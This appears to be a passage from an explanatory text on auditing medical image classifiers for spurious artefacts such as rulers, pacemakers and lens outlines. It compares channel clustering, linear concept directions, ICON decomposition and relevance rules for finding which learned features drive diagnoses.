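Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring medical AI safety*, audited VGG-16 and ResNet-50 networks, along with vision transformers, on skin images, endoscopy of the gut and chest X-rays. They also tested a one-dimensional convolutional network on heart recordings. Some artefacts were already in the data, such as pacemakers, which are more common in X-rays of enlarged hearts. The researchers planted others, for example by adding timestamps to endoscopy images of diseased patients and brightening the X-rays of enlarged hearts.

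One way to look for misleading channels without a list of concepts is to compare how relevant each channel is across many images, place channels with similar patterns close together on a map, and look for small groups apart from the rest. In the skin-cancer ResNet-50, such groups responded to rulers and to a bluish tint. The brightened X-rays did not show up clearly on the map, perhaps because example images of a brightness channel look like ordinary X-rays, but they were easy to find by grouping the images according to which channels were relevant to each. The planted timestamp was also hard to spot as an unusual channel because the network used it constantly.

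Pahde and colleagues also compared single channels with directions that combine all the channels of a layer. They trained a simple classifier to separate images with an artefact from images without it and used its weights $h$ as the direction. A new image with activations $a(x)$ then has the score

$$s(x) = h^{\top} a(x).$$

They ranked unseen images by this score or by the activation of the single channel that had worked best on other images. The directions were generally better at ranking images with artefacts above clean ones, although the best layer depended on the artefact. Auditors who look only for a channel labelled "pacemaker" could therefore miss that a network detects pacemakers with many weakly responding channels. Detection spread across many channels may also be why deleting 40 channels did so little in the melanoma audit. But finding a direction requires example images of the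 artefact, so directions can't help until someone suspects it.

### Present in a layer but not used

Finding such a direction shows that a layer contains information about an artefact, but not that the network uses it. A detector can even succeed by picking up something correlated with the artefact. For example, if most images with a ruler show melanoma, a classifier trained to find rulers can partly succeed by finding melanoma.

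In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) measured how serious this error can be. They trained ten VGG-16 networks on skin images, with the black outline of a microscope lens pasted onto between 0 and 90 per cent of the melanoma images. They compared ordinary detectors with their own method, ICON, which considers all the concepts together. For each layer, ICON calculates how much of the variation in the activations each concept explains, given the other concepts and the diagnosis. If two concepts explain some of the same variation, ICON credits it to the stronger one.

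One of the networks was trained on images without the microscope artefact, so it could not have learned to associate the artefact with melanoma. The researchers tested this network on sets of images in which the correlation between the artefact and melanoma ranged from 0.30 to 0.94. The importance that an ordinary detector assigned to the artefact rose with the correlation, up to 12 per cent of the total for all concepts. The importance that ICON assigned to it stayed below 1 per cent in the last two layers. Across the ten networks, the artefact's importance to the final score, as measured by ICON, rose from about 0 to 43 per cent as the artefact became more common in training.

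The early layers of the clean network contained information about the microscope, because it was visible in the test images, but the later layers filtered that information out. In a network that had learned to rely on the microscope, the information remained through to the final score. A channel in an early layer could therefore be accurately labeled "microscope" in both networks but influence the diagnosis only in the second.

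ICON works on whole layers, so it can't identify the channels responsible. It also requires someone to label the concepts in a few hundred images first. Giving the overlap to the stronger concept prevents false alarms but might also hide a second artefact that nearly always appears with the first. Rane and colleagues report how much variation the given concepts leave unexplained. If much is unexplained, the list may lack an important concept, or the layer may encode a listed one in a way that a linear method can't detect.

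### Negative evidence and unnamed channels

Relevance is more closely tied to the decision than a label or a detector, but its value depends on the rule for passing it down. In the earlier car example, a wheel channel contributed 6 to a response and a sky channel contributed −1, totalling 5. The basic rule gives them relevances of 6 and −1. A common variant counts only positive contributions, giving 5 to the wheel and nothing to the sky. An explanation based on this variant would omit the sky, even though removing its signal would raise the response to 6. Dreyer and colleagues used a combination of rules that includes this variant to trace how the ResNet-50 recognises an ox. Percentages from papers that use different rules are not directly comparable, and negative relevance can make the positive shares add up to more than 100 per cent.

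Whatever rule is used to select them, a list of named channels can leave out much of the score. In the ox audit, Dreyer and colleagues ignored every channel whose relevance stayed below 2.8 per cent on all test images of the class. This is a sensible way to keep a diagram readable, but 20 omitted channels with 2.5 per cent each would together account for half of a score. The risk varies between networks. In the ResNet-50, a single channel reached up to 60.8 per cent of the relevance for an ox, so a short explanation can sometimes cover most of the decision. In the VGG-16, no channel exceeded 8.0 per cent, so even a perfect description of the ten strongest channels could account for at most 80 per cent of the score, and usually much less.
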